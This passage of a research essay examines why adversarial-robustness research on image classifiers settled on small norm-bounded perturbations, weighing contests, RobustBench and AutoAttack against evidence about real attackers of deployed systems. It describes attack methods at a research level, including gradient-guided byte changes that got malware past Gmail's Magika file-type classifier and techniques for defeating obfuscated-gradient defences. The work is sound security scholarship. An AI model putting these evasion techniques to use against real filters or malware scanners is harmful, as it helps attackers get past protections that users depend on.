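The same paper shows how publishing winning entries could keep a line of work going. Several top teams described their methods in the contest report, and the 2017 winners also wrote separate papers on their denoiser and their momentum attack. The new method then used the momentum attack as a component and as the baseline to beat. In this way the contest probably drew attention to transfer attacks. Kurakin and colleagues note that most published attacks at the time assumed full access to the model, whereas contest entrants had none. The contest therefore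 probably influenced which norm-bounded problem people studied, by moving them away from the most common one.

Ready-made code also made the setting easy to work in, though much of it existed before the contest. The first edition of the manual for CleverHans, a library of attack programs, came out in October 2016. In the later edition, *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the fast gradient sign method takes a single function call, with ε as a parameter. Xie and colleagues could use this library for all the attacks they compared with their own. The contest added baseline programs and new images, but researchers in early 2017 could already run a norm-bounded attack without writing the code themselves.

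RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, provides a function that takes a model and the names of a dataset and a norm, and returns standard and robust accuracy. It also offers more than 80 robust models for download. Someone who wants to study a different kind of attack has to decide what the attacker may do, write the attack, find a way to check the labels and rerun older defences for comparison. This difference in effort gives a researcher with a deadline a strong reason to stay with the norm bound.

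A single ranking number has a similar effect. Anyone can see whether a new defence beats the old ones, so authors probably expect reviewers to ask. Such expectations are hard to document, but Croce and colleagues show how rules of good measurement can favour the standard setting. They repeat Nicholas Carlini's criticisms of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, including that it tested defences under threat models they had not been trained for. RobustBench therefore tests each model under the norm it was trained for. This is fair to defenders who claimed robustness only under that norm, but it means a defence can top the ranking while failing against every other kind of change.

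Croce and colleagues started their leaderboard with L-infinity and L2 because these were "the most studied settings in the literature", not because they thought them the most realistic. They took the limits from earlier papers too. Their choice then gave later researchers another reason to use the same settings, a feedback loop that could keep a setting in use long after anyone has argued for it.

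### Looking for the contest in later work

If the 2017 contest had steered research on defences, later papers should share some of its particular choices. The contest used ImageNet-style pictures and four different limits on perturbation size, gave the attacker no access to the model, and averaged a defence's results over all attacks. The usual test for a defence now uses CIFAR-10 and a single limit of 8/255, gives the attacker full access, and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands every attack. Both use the L-infinity norm, but researchers were already using it before the contest.

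The usual test looks much more like the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Their challenge was also a contest, so a contest may have set the standard. But the same group also published a training method that worked, a mathematical framework and downloadable networks. Croce and colleagues report that it became common to test new attacks on these networks because they had withstood many thorough evaluations. This evidence doesn't show how much the public challenge contributed and how much researchers just wanted a defence that had held up.

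A more direct test would be to count papers by threat model in each year before and after 2017. The published totals are too coarse for this. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had found "well over fifty" recent papers that followed the standard rules, but they did not break them down by year. Croce and colleagues cite more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, across all threat models. Even a sharp rise after 2017 would be hard to interpret, because the contest and the paper by Mądry and colleagues appeared in the same summer.

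### Other reasons to study small changes

The norm bound's mathematical convenience alone could explain much of its popularity. Szegedy and colleagues needed a slow optimisation for each image. An L-infinity limit let Goodfellow and colleagues replace this with one gradient computation, which made it practical to generate attacks throughout training. Mądry and colleagues later found that taking many small steps gave consistent results from different starting points, which gave researchers an attack that was fast and fairly dependable.

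Theory also needs a precisely defined set of permitted changes. The two-level optimization problem behind adversarial training depends on one, and Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. A rule such as "the picture must still show a cat" doesn't define a set that anyone can write down. Theorists still work with norms for this reason, even though they aren't competing on a leaderboard. The introduction to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input and then formalizes this as a very small ‖x − x̃‖, where x̃ is the altered input.

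Image classification was also convenient because entrants could start from existing ImageNet classifiers and concentrate on attack and defence. The contest's organisers used one of these classifiers to propose labels for their new pictures, and people then checked the labels.

A contest depends on the norm bound most when checking that altered images still show what the originals did. The organisers had 6,000 original images, few enough for people to verify the labels by hand. But in the final, each defence had to classify the output of 145 attacks on 5,000 images, or 725,000 altered images. If attackers had been free to make any change, someone would have had to check each of these. The L-infinity limit made that unnecessary. So part of the influence ran from small perturbations to contests, because the small-perturbation rule made a large automatic contest possible.

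These reasons applied before 2017 and would have continued to apply without a contest. When the contest began, there was also an alternative, because security researchers had studied spam filters and malware detectors for years under other rules. Most papers on small perturbations already had little connection with that work, a separation that Gilmer and colleagues point out.

### The standard setting in 2025 and 2026

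Researchers still regularly use the CIFAR-10 setting with a limit of 8/255. The RobustBench paper plotted 54 models for it, and Bunzel's 2026 analysis covered 98. Competing also takes more data and computation than it used to. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), the largest adversarial training run for CIFAR-10 used 300 million different images, most of them presumably synthetic, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

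Habibi and colleagues wanted to avoid that expense. They built a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators, trained it first to predict one altered view of a picture from another, and never showed it adversarial examples. The network is ineligible for RobustBench, which excludes models with random components, because its oscillators start from random states. Even so, the paper's main result uses the leaderboard's L-infinity limit of 8/255, with 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack for random models. Its L2 limit of 0.5 also matches the leaderboard's. They included RobustBench scores for context and warned that the figures are not directly comparable.

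This is only one paper, but it is informative because Habibi and colleagues could not have gained a place on the leaderboard. They most likely kept the leaderboard's dataset and limits because readers know what a score in that setting means. They describe evaluating with AutoAttack and reporting on RobustBench as common for CIFAR classifiers without random components.

Some recent work gives the norm bound a smaller role. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness, fairness between classes, reliance on the background, and accuracy on corrupted pictures and on sketches. It measured adversarial robustness with the fast gradient sign method from 2014 and the projected gradient attack that Mądry and colleagues popularised in 2017, and a check with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. The study was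 designed to look well beyond a single score, but the part that involved an attacker still used the usual small changes to pixel values.

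## Why is the small-perturbation attacker called unrealistic?

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the norm-bounded rules describe any real attacker. They considered what an attacker would want from various products and services that use machine learning, and what obstacles the attacker would face. They call these scenarios sketches because they did not know every detail of the systems.

### Five kinds of attacker freedom

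Their classification depends mainly on whether the attacker can choose the starting input and on what the finished input must still look like or do.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker may do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input so slightly that no person can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
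| Non-suspicious input | Supply any input that seems ordinary to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Supply any input that carries certain content or does a certain job | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone pirating a boxing match has to show that match, but can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and accept these changes as long as they can follow the fight. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person has similar freedom, because the victim must be recognisable but nobody will compare the upload with the original file.

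A non-suspicious attack involves a person who might intervene. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from an area, where cameras compare every face with a list and guards watch for odd behaviour without knowing the banned faces. Any member of the group can try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for a normal, uncovered face. The size of the change doesn't matter, because the guards never see the face without the disguise. Gilmer and colleagues admit that their voice assistant example is weaker, because it only works if someone is in the room to become suspicious and the device does not confirm the command aloud.

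Spammers and malware authors usually have no original input to stay close to. A spammer who puts an advertisement in an image can design the whole image to get past the filter.

The norm-bounded rules come closest to the first row of the table, the one without an example. Gilmer and colleagues grant that subtlety often helps attackers, since a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny. But none of the attacks in their cases depended on subtlety. If an invisible change fails, the attacker can make a visible one or start from a different input. A size limit is only realistic if something outside the game enforces it, such as a guard who would notice a larger change.

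### The scenarios that papers used

Papers on defences sometimes named a real threat, though usually in passing. Gilmer and colleagues examined five of these scenarios, checking whether the norm-bounded rules fitted each one and whether someone with the stated goal would bother with an adversarial example.

The most common scenario was an attacker altering a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. The attacker doesn't need to keep the alteration small, and the published attacks with real signs used obvious changes. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down would be easier, require no knowledge of machine learning, and work in any light and from any angle. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway, because signs fall over in the wind and some people wear T-shirts with road signs on them.

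Two papers presented defenses for malware classifiers against attackers who could change only a few of the features the classifier reads. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware writers would start from a randomly chosen malicious program and make so few changes. Malware writers can rewrite a program in many ways without reducing the damage it does, and some malware already encrypts its contents and varies its own code.

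Another scenario came from an attack on face recognition, in which the attacker wore specially made glasses to pass for someone allowed into a building. If a guard is present, the disguise must also fool the guard, and a good prosthetic mask would fool both the guard and the face recognition system. If nobody is watching, the glasses don't need to look normal.

Making software misread a licence plate may not help a driver avoid traffic fines, because people can review the photographs. This weakens the case for subtle changes to the plate, which might seem useful in case the police stop the driver for something else. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or some fake mud would also defeat a human reviewer.

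In the last scenario, an attacker alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank employee who looks at the stored image will see the mismatch and reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery would probably go undetected for longer.

These arguments support different conclusions. The sign, the glasses and the licence plate show that an attacker has easier options today, but that could change if defenders made those options harder. Knocking down a sign also requires someone to be at the intersection, whereas an attacker can copy a malicious file thousands of times once it works. The malware case is therefore better evidence that attackers have no reason to keep changes small than that they would avoid adversarial examples altogether.

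### Who would notice the change?

Even if an attacker did have to escape notice, an Lp norm would be a poor way to describe the limit. The one-pixel shift is hard to see but large in norm, so two images can look alike without being close in norm. Gilmer and colleagues also reproduce a set of images from vision research, all at the same L2 distance from one photograph. Some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged. Raising ε enough to permit the shift would therefore also permit changes that anyone would see. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely.

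Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in norm is not sufficient for images to look alike either. In online studies, changes within commonly used limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 could still make an image look different to participants. This is a problem for automatic scoring as well as for realism, because the scoring assumes that no permitted change affects the correct label.

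Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) made a seemingly opposite complaint in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*. They called AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because it changes images so much that simple software can detect the attack.

They trained a wide network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with no defence, and attacked it with AutoAttack and five other methods. They then trained detectors to tell attacked images from clean ones. The detectors worked on the Fourier transform of an image, which describes how much of it consists of coarse shading and how much of finer and finer detail. An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the network and also escaped the detector:

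success under detection = (share of images that fool the network) × (share of attacked images that the detector misses)

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a detector that takes only the image as input and uses a vote among many decision trees. DeepFool, like Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

| Attack | Fools the network | Also escapes the detector |
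| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.4% | 9.8% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.4% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 42.7% |

AutoAttack became easier to detect in larger images. On versions of ImageNet with sides of 32, 64 and 128 pixels, its success rate under detection was 11.0%, 4.3% and 0.7% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack fell less, from 48.3% to 46.0% and 41.3%. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small images may not carry over to practical applications, and that an overly strong benchmark might hold back defences that would be useful in practice.

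There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, the network had no defence, so tiny changes were enough to fool it. Against an adversarially trained network, DeepFool and the L2 attack would need larger changes, which the detector might catch. Second, the detector raised false alarms. If half the test images were clean, the published scores imply that it flagged about 8% of the clean ones, which would be a heavy burden for a service that is rarely attacked.

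The bigger problem is that none of the attacks were designed with the detector in mind. Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten detection methods in 2017 by designing attacks against them. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the difficulty depends on who moves first. Any fixed attack program produces a recognisable kind of image, so a defender who sees enough examples can learn to spot them. If the attacker moves second and can study the detector, there is no fixed kind of image to learn. Lorenz and colleagues trained their detectors on images from the attacks they were testing, so their defender always moved second.

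The two complaints can both be true, because neither attacker has any particular reason to stop at 8/255. That limit can be far tighter than any constraint on someone streaming a pirated boxing match and still too loose for someone who has to get past a statistical detector. But the complaints lead to different remedies. The attacks that did well against the detectors were also small changes computed from gradients, so Lorenz and colleagues' results favour a tighter norm-bounded test. A smaller ε would make the test even less realistic for the attackers whom Gilmer and colleagues consider plausible.

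### The test-set attack

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unperturbed images and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on such images, so all were vulnerable. Many were more vulnerable than an undefended model, because the defence had lowered accuracy on clean images.

With ordinary training, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 4.8% of clean images, so an attacker drawing test images at random would need about 21 tries on average to find an error. Adversarial training raised the error rate to 12.7% and cut this to about 8 tries. Robust models have since become more accurate on clean images. The top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 misclassified 6.3% of them, or about one in 16.

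People do attack classifiers in this way, if only for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning and couldn't see inside the model.

The paper concludes from this that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should count as making a system less secure, unless its designers can justify the trade-off. It adds that a model that errs on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed and explained his view in a separate subsection.

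Goodfellow argued that the volume of a model's errors in the space of possible inputs usually doesn't matter. For security, it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against several models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces one altered image for each original. Together these images take up no volume in the input space, so nobody would hit one by chance. Yet an attacker can compute one in a single step, and most undefended models get nearly all of them wrong.

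He also thought that ordinary test sets were a poor guide to the conditions a deployed model would face. It is too optimistic to assume that no attacker will ever turn up, and too pessimistic to assume that every input comes from one. The right trade-off depends on the share q of inputs that come from an attacker:

expected accuracy = (1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on clean images by 7.9 percentage points and left it with 45.8% accuracy under the twenty-step attack. If the ordinary network got nothing right under that attack, adversarial training would raise overall accuracy once attacks made up more than 7.9 / (7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%, of inputs. The paper reproduces a similar comparison by Goodfellow and two colleagues, in which one defence was worth using if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks.

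This is a good answer to the argument about volume. However, q covers only attacks that obey the norm limit, because the robust accuracy in the formula measures performance only against those attacks. If real attackers crop, cover and redraw their images, q may be close to zero even for a service under constant attack. Using Goodfellow's calculation therefore requires evidence about what attackers do.

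### What attackers of deployed systems do

That evidence was thin for years. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still described it as unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, then looked for real cases. The group first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient computation.

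They then studied a commercial deep learning detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades. The project's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

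The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, because those were the ones sent for checking. An attacker with gradients could keep modifying a page until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence, and that page would never have entered the sample. The case shows that simple tricks still work against a modern detector, but it is weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

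Facebook's spam filter shows why an attack on a single model may fail. Its four layers each combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many trial messages, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the filter's verdict is delayed and combines several layers, a spammer may get no usable feedback or may not know that a model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers have to beat a whole system, while researchers mostly test the model alone. They also looked at a 2021 phishing contest, where the first- and third-placed teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

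Their review of the literature suggests that academic security work had its own narrow focus. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, they classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the cost of human labour. These figures show that researchers rarely compared the cost of an attack with that of its alternatives, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. They don't show how many papers used a norm limit, so we can't tell from them how far the image contests shaped the field.

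Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence for images. In *Stealthy Porn*, they studied sexually explicit pictures that criminals had altered to get past content filters and used as advertisements. In one case, the advertisement led to the promoted site through a link shortener run by Sina and a redirection service at SoHu, both large Chinese internet companies.

Besides adding promotional text, the advertisers altered the pictures with noise, transparent boxes, unusual shapes and changes of colour. Yuan and colleagues contrast these pictures with the adversarial examples in the research literature, whose noise is small and almost invisible, and with corrupted images, which are so noisy that they no longer mean anything. These advertisers were real attackers of image classifiers, and they ignored the size limit. They could make a picture as ugly as necessary, provided that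 customers could still see what was on offer. Gilmer and colleagues' term for this is a content-constrained attack, and the people looking at the picture are once again on the attacker's side.

Researchers who study network intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins in network traffic, make a similar case. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a real intruder cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, and outsiders are not supposed to be able to query it. The features that describe network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each of them freely. Changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical. The paper adds, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder ever using gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against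 ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) also draws on Apruzzese's work for this point, so the claim rests on fewer independent searches than the number of papers repeating it would suggest.

### How much access do attackers have?

Whether attackers can compute gradients depends partly on what companies let outsiders see. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Each described one project in an anonymous questionnaire between April and July 2023.

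Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. 34.6% reported that outsiders had access to the inputs, whether or not they could also see the model. In practice, then, few systems are designed to give outsiders the access that RobustBench's fully informed attacker has.

Black-box research did not match practice very well either. The survey compared the number of queries companies allow with the fewest that each of 11 published attacks needed.

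| Queries open to outsiders | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – |

About 19% of respondents did not answer this question. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most of the attacks needed a number in between. The attacks still have some use, because about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries. Grosse and colleagues found that all six attack types they examined were possible in some real systems, but that researchers had mostly been too generous in what they assumed the attacker could do.

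Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs or anything else. Grosse and colleagues call for more work on transfer attacks for such cases. Attackers in the NIPS 2017 contest were in this position, so in one respect the contest was closer to practice than the leaderboard that later corrected the contest's scoring.

A determined attacker can probably learn more than the survey suggests. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) said they took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use its gradients to build an attack that may also work on the further-trained version. The survey had no question about how far an attacker could alter an input, so its results concern the attacker's knowledge and neither strengthen nor weaken the case against the size limit.

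### Why missing evidence proves little

Apruzzese and colleagues do not claim to have proved the title of their paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They call the proof a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for something that is practically impossible to prove, and write that attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to show it. If someone later finds a file or page that got past a filter, it may not be clear whether the attacker calculated the changes or guessed them. They therefore call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples.

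Another possible reason nobody has seen such attacks is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who points out that cybercrime is a business. In his view, the expensive part of an adversarial attack is not the optimisation but building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark for defenders to recognise. On this account, attackers avoid gradient-based methods for economic reasons and could take them up if the economics changed.

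An attack on Gmail's malware filter suggests how that could happen. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the real system, carried out with Google engineers. Running the best malware scanners on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first compares a file with known malware and then uses file-type detectors to choose a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents. One detector is a neural network called Magika. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed to catch it.

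Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same weights, so the researchers had white-box access to part of an otherwise closed system. They adapted a method from attacks on language models. Their program uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each byte it may change, tries a random batch, keeps the best one and repeats. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent malware to themselves and showed that it could get past the whole pipeline.

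Nasr and colleagues argue that this attack was easier than the usual route, which is to write malware that hides its behaviour from an advanced scanner. An adversarial example was therefore a sensible choice for the attacker, a case that Gilmer and colleagues had failed to find among the malware papers of 2018. But the attackers were researchers, several of them at the company that runs the filter, and the attack assumes that the malware is new enough to pass the first check. Nasr and colleagues also say that there are very few known cases of real adversaries using gradients to harm a production system.

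The study led Google to deploy a hardened version of the classifier, against which even an attacker with large resources succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. The researchers wanted to make attacks hard enough that the classifier was no longer the weakest part of the system, rather than to make it completely robust.

Nasr and colleagues limited the number of bytes an attack could change, which is a limit on L0 distance, but they did not claim that it restricts a real attacker. No person judges whether a file still looks like the original. A malicious file stays malicious after 1,000 changed bytes if it still runs, and an attacker can rewrite a hidden comment in a web page at any length without changing what the reader sees. Nasr and colleagues counted bytes because the undefended model eventually failed every time, and a 100% success rate would not have let them compare defences.

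## What did a fixed threat model make measurable?

People who defend the norm bound, epsilon, usually argue that an exact limit lets anyone check whether a defence works as its inventors say, even if no real attacker obeys that limit. Nasr and colleagues give a similar reason for counting bytes.

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying robustness. One is to protect a system that people will attack, and this is where a realistic attacker matters most. Another is to learn how a model behaves at its worst. If a system fails once in a billion random conditions, a tester who tries a million of them has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. A deliberate search may find one, and if a strong attacker can't, bad luck probably won't break the system either. The third is to compare machines with people. Image classifiers come close to human accuracy on many benchmarks but fail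 under changes that hardly affect people, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy doesn't.

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary because an attacker who can make every change inside the norm bound, and some others as well, can still use any small change that succeeds. A model's accuracy against this attacker therefore can't be higher than its accuracy inside the bound. Low accuracy inside the bound rules out security against the freer attacker, but high accuracy doesn't establish it, because the test doesn't cover the attacker's other changes.

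This reasoning holds strictly only if the real attacker can make all the small changes. Someone uploading a picture to a content filter can set every pixel value exactly, but someone showing a printed sign to a camera can't, and a malware author has to keep the file working. Even the uploader has to find the right change, which is hard without access to the model. So for many attackers, the link between failing the simple test and failing in practice is a plausible guess, which Carlini and colleagues themselves qualify with "almost certainly".

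### Claims that anyone can refute

Suppose a paper claims that a CIFAR-10 model keeps 60% accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. To refute this, a critic only needs a set of altered test images on which the accuracy is lower. Anyone can compare them with the originals, check that no value has changed by more than 8/255 and run the model. Carlini and colleagues ask critics to stay within the limits that a defence states. If the stated claim is robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack under another norm may be useful research, but it doesn't refute that claim.

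Athalye and colleagues applied this standard to nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper claimed white-box robustness but did not prove it. Seven of the defences deprived the attacker of useful gradients without removing the model's errors, an effect Athalye and colleagues call "obfuscated gradients".

One cause is an operation with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence g rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the picture to the classifier f. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient of f(g(x)) is zero almost everywhere and the attacker learns nothing from it. But g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can run f(g(x)) as usual and compute the gradient as if g left the picture unchanged. Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still succeeds over many steps. For defences that used randomness,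 including the random resizing from the 2017 contest, the attackers averaged gradients over many random draws.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, each within the limit stated in its own paper. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, two fell to 5% and 9%, and one kept 55%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47%, and the attacks did not contradict its paper's claims.

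The exact limit also let researchers detect a weak test before anyone found a better attack. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a proper attack must do at least as well at the larger limit. With no limit, it should reduce any classifier to 0% accuracy. An attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If results violate one of these rules, the attack is probably getting stuck, and the defence's score is little evidence of robustness.

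Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the exercise with thirteen newer defences. Testing had improved by then. In 2017, almost no researchers had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence, on their own defences. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences. The researchers who proposed them had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what to change for the new one.

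One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and its gradients are of little use to the attacker. According to a note on the RobustBench leaderboard, the 2020 attack reduced a k-Winners-Take-All network to 0.16% accuracy, even with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training fails to find the network's errors, the network doesn't learn to correct them.

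Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen papers to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. But all the papers had passed review at leading conferences, and the inventors of twelve of the defenses accepted that the attacks worked. The inventors of the other defense never replied to the first message. The two sides would have found it much harder to agree if they had first had to settle what counted as a fair attack.

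### What AutoAttack can and cannot automate

Each of these attacks took skilled manual work. AutoAttack replaces part of that work with a fixed procedure that has no settings for the user to choose.

| Part of AutoAttack | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Projected gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss | Adjusts its own step size, which users often choose badly |
| The same attack on a ratio of score differences | Still works when a model's scores are so large that cross-entropy goes flat |
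| Targeted FAB attack | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of raising the loss within a fixed limit |
| Square Attack | Needs no gradients, so it can catch models whose gradients mislead |

The second row deals with a problem of scale. If a two-class model gives the correct class a score of 2 and the other class 0, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.13. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the loss drops to about two billionths and its slope nearly vanishes. A ratio of score differences is unaffected by the multiplication, so the attacker can still use its slope.

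Croce and colleagues show the effect in an example with 50 test images, 46 of which the model labels correctly when not attacked. An ordinary projected gradient attack reduced the model's accuracy to 58%. AutoAttack's first part made the model misclassify 19 of those 46 images, which reduced accuracy to 54%, and its second part made the model misclassify one more, which reduced accuracy to 52%.

For most models on the leaderboard, no other attack has done much better than AutoAttack. Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, only four lost more than one percentage point of accuracy to a further attack. But not every model has faced a determined attempt to break it, and some of the drops were large. Accuracy under attack fell from 71.28% to 64.20% for a network built partly from differential equations, and from 18.50% to 7.40% for a k-Winners-Take-All network.

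The other two exceptions both used MeanSparse, an operation added to an already trained network. A third MeanSparse model is on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
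| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to improve the robust accuracy of all three networks by one to two percentage points. An attack adapted to MeanSparse left each network slightly below its original accuracy. The leaderboard ranks models by the lower figure, but in 2026 Bunzel still described the first of these models as the most robust, using the higher figure of 75.28%.

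The gap can be far larger for defences that the leaderboard doesn't admit. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defence that adds noise to copies of a picture at several resolutions and takes predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax rescales these predictions, then uses one of the higher scores across the layers for each class instead of the average. The defence's inventors had reported good results under AutoAttack. Using their code, Zhang and colleagues got 88.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 61.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

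They then adapted the attack step by step:

1. A plain projected gradient attack with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0%.
2. They attacked a copy of the model in which a simple average replaced CrossMax, and transferred the altered images to the real one. This left 32.6%.
3. Averaging the gradient over the model's random noise left 27.5%.
4. More steps, more averaging and a different loss left 11.3%.

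Combined with a second attack, this reduced accuracy to 10.9%. The figures come from only 100 test images, but a drop of 50 points is far too large to be due to chance.

The first version of this study was wrong. Its program ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's change from the previous attack's output, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug, and the critics published corrected results in which the attack still broke the defence. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. Because the limit was exact, the first attack could be shown to be unfair.

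### What a proof adds

A certified defence comes with a proof that there are no errors within a stated bound, whereas an attack can only show that errors exist. To obtain such a proof with randomised smoothing, the defender trains a model on noisy images, runs it on many noisy copies of each new picture, perhaps 1,000, and takes the most common answer. The standard version of the proof comes from a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, which Croce and colleagues cite as an example of a concrete guarantee.

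Let the noise in each pixel value follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let p be the probability that the model answers "cat" for a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the overall answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Its value at 0.9 is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 nine times out of ten. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

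The proof rests on how much two clouds of noisy pictures overlap. When an attacker changes the picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, most of the new cloud lies where the old one was, so the model's answers can't change much. The worst case for the defender is a model whose "cat" region ends at a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path. After a move of length d, the probability of "cat" is then

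Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

and no other shape of region makes it fall further. It reaches one half when d equals R. In the example, a change at the leaderboard's L2 limit of 0.5 would still leave at least 61% of the noisy copies labelled "cat".

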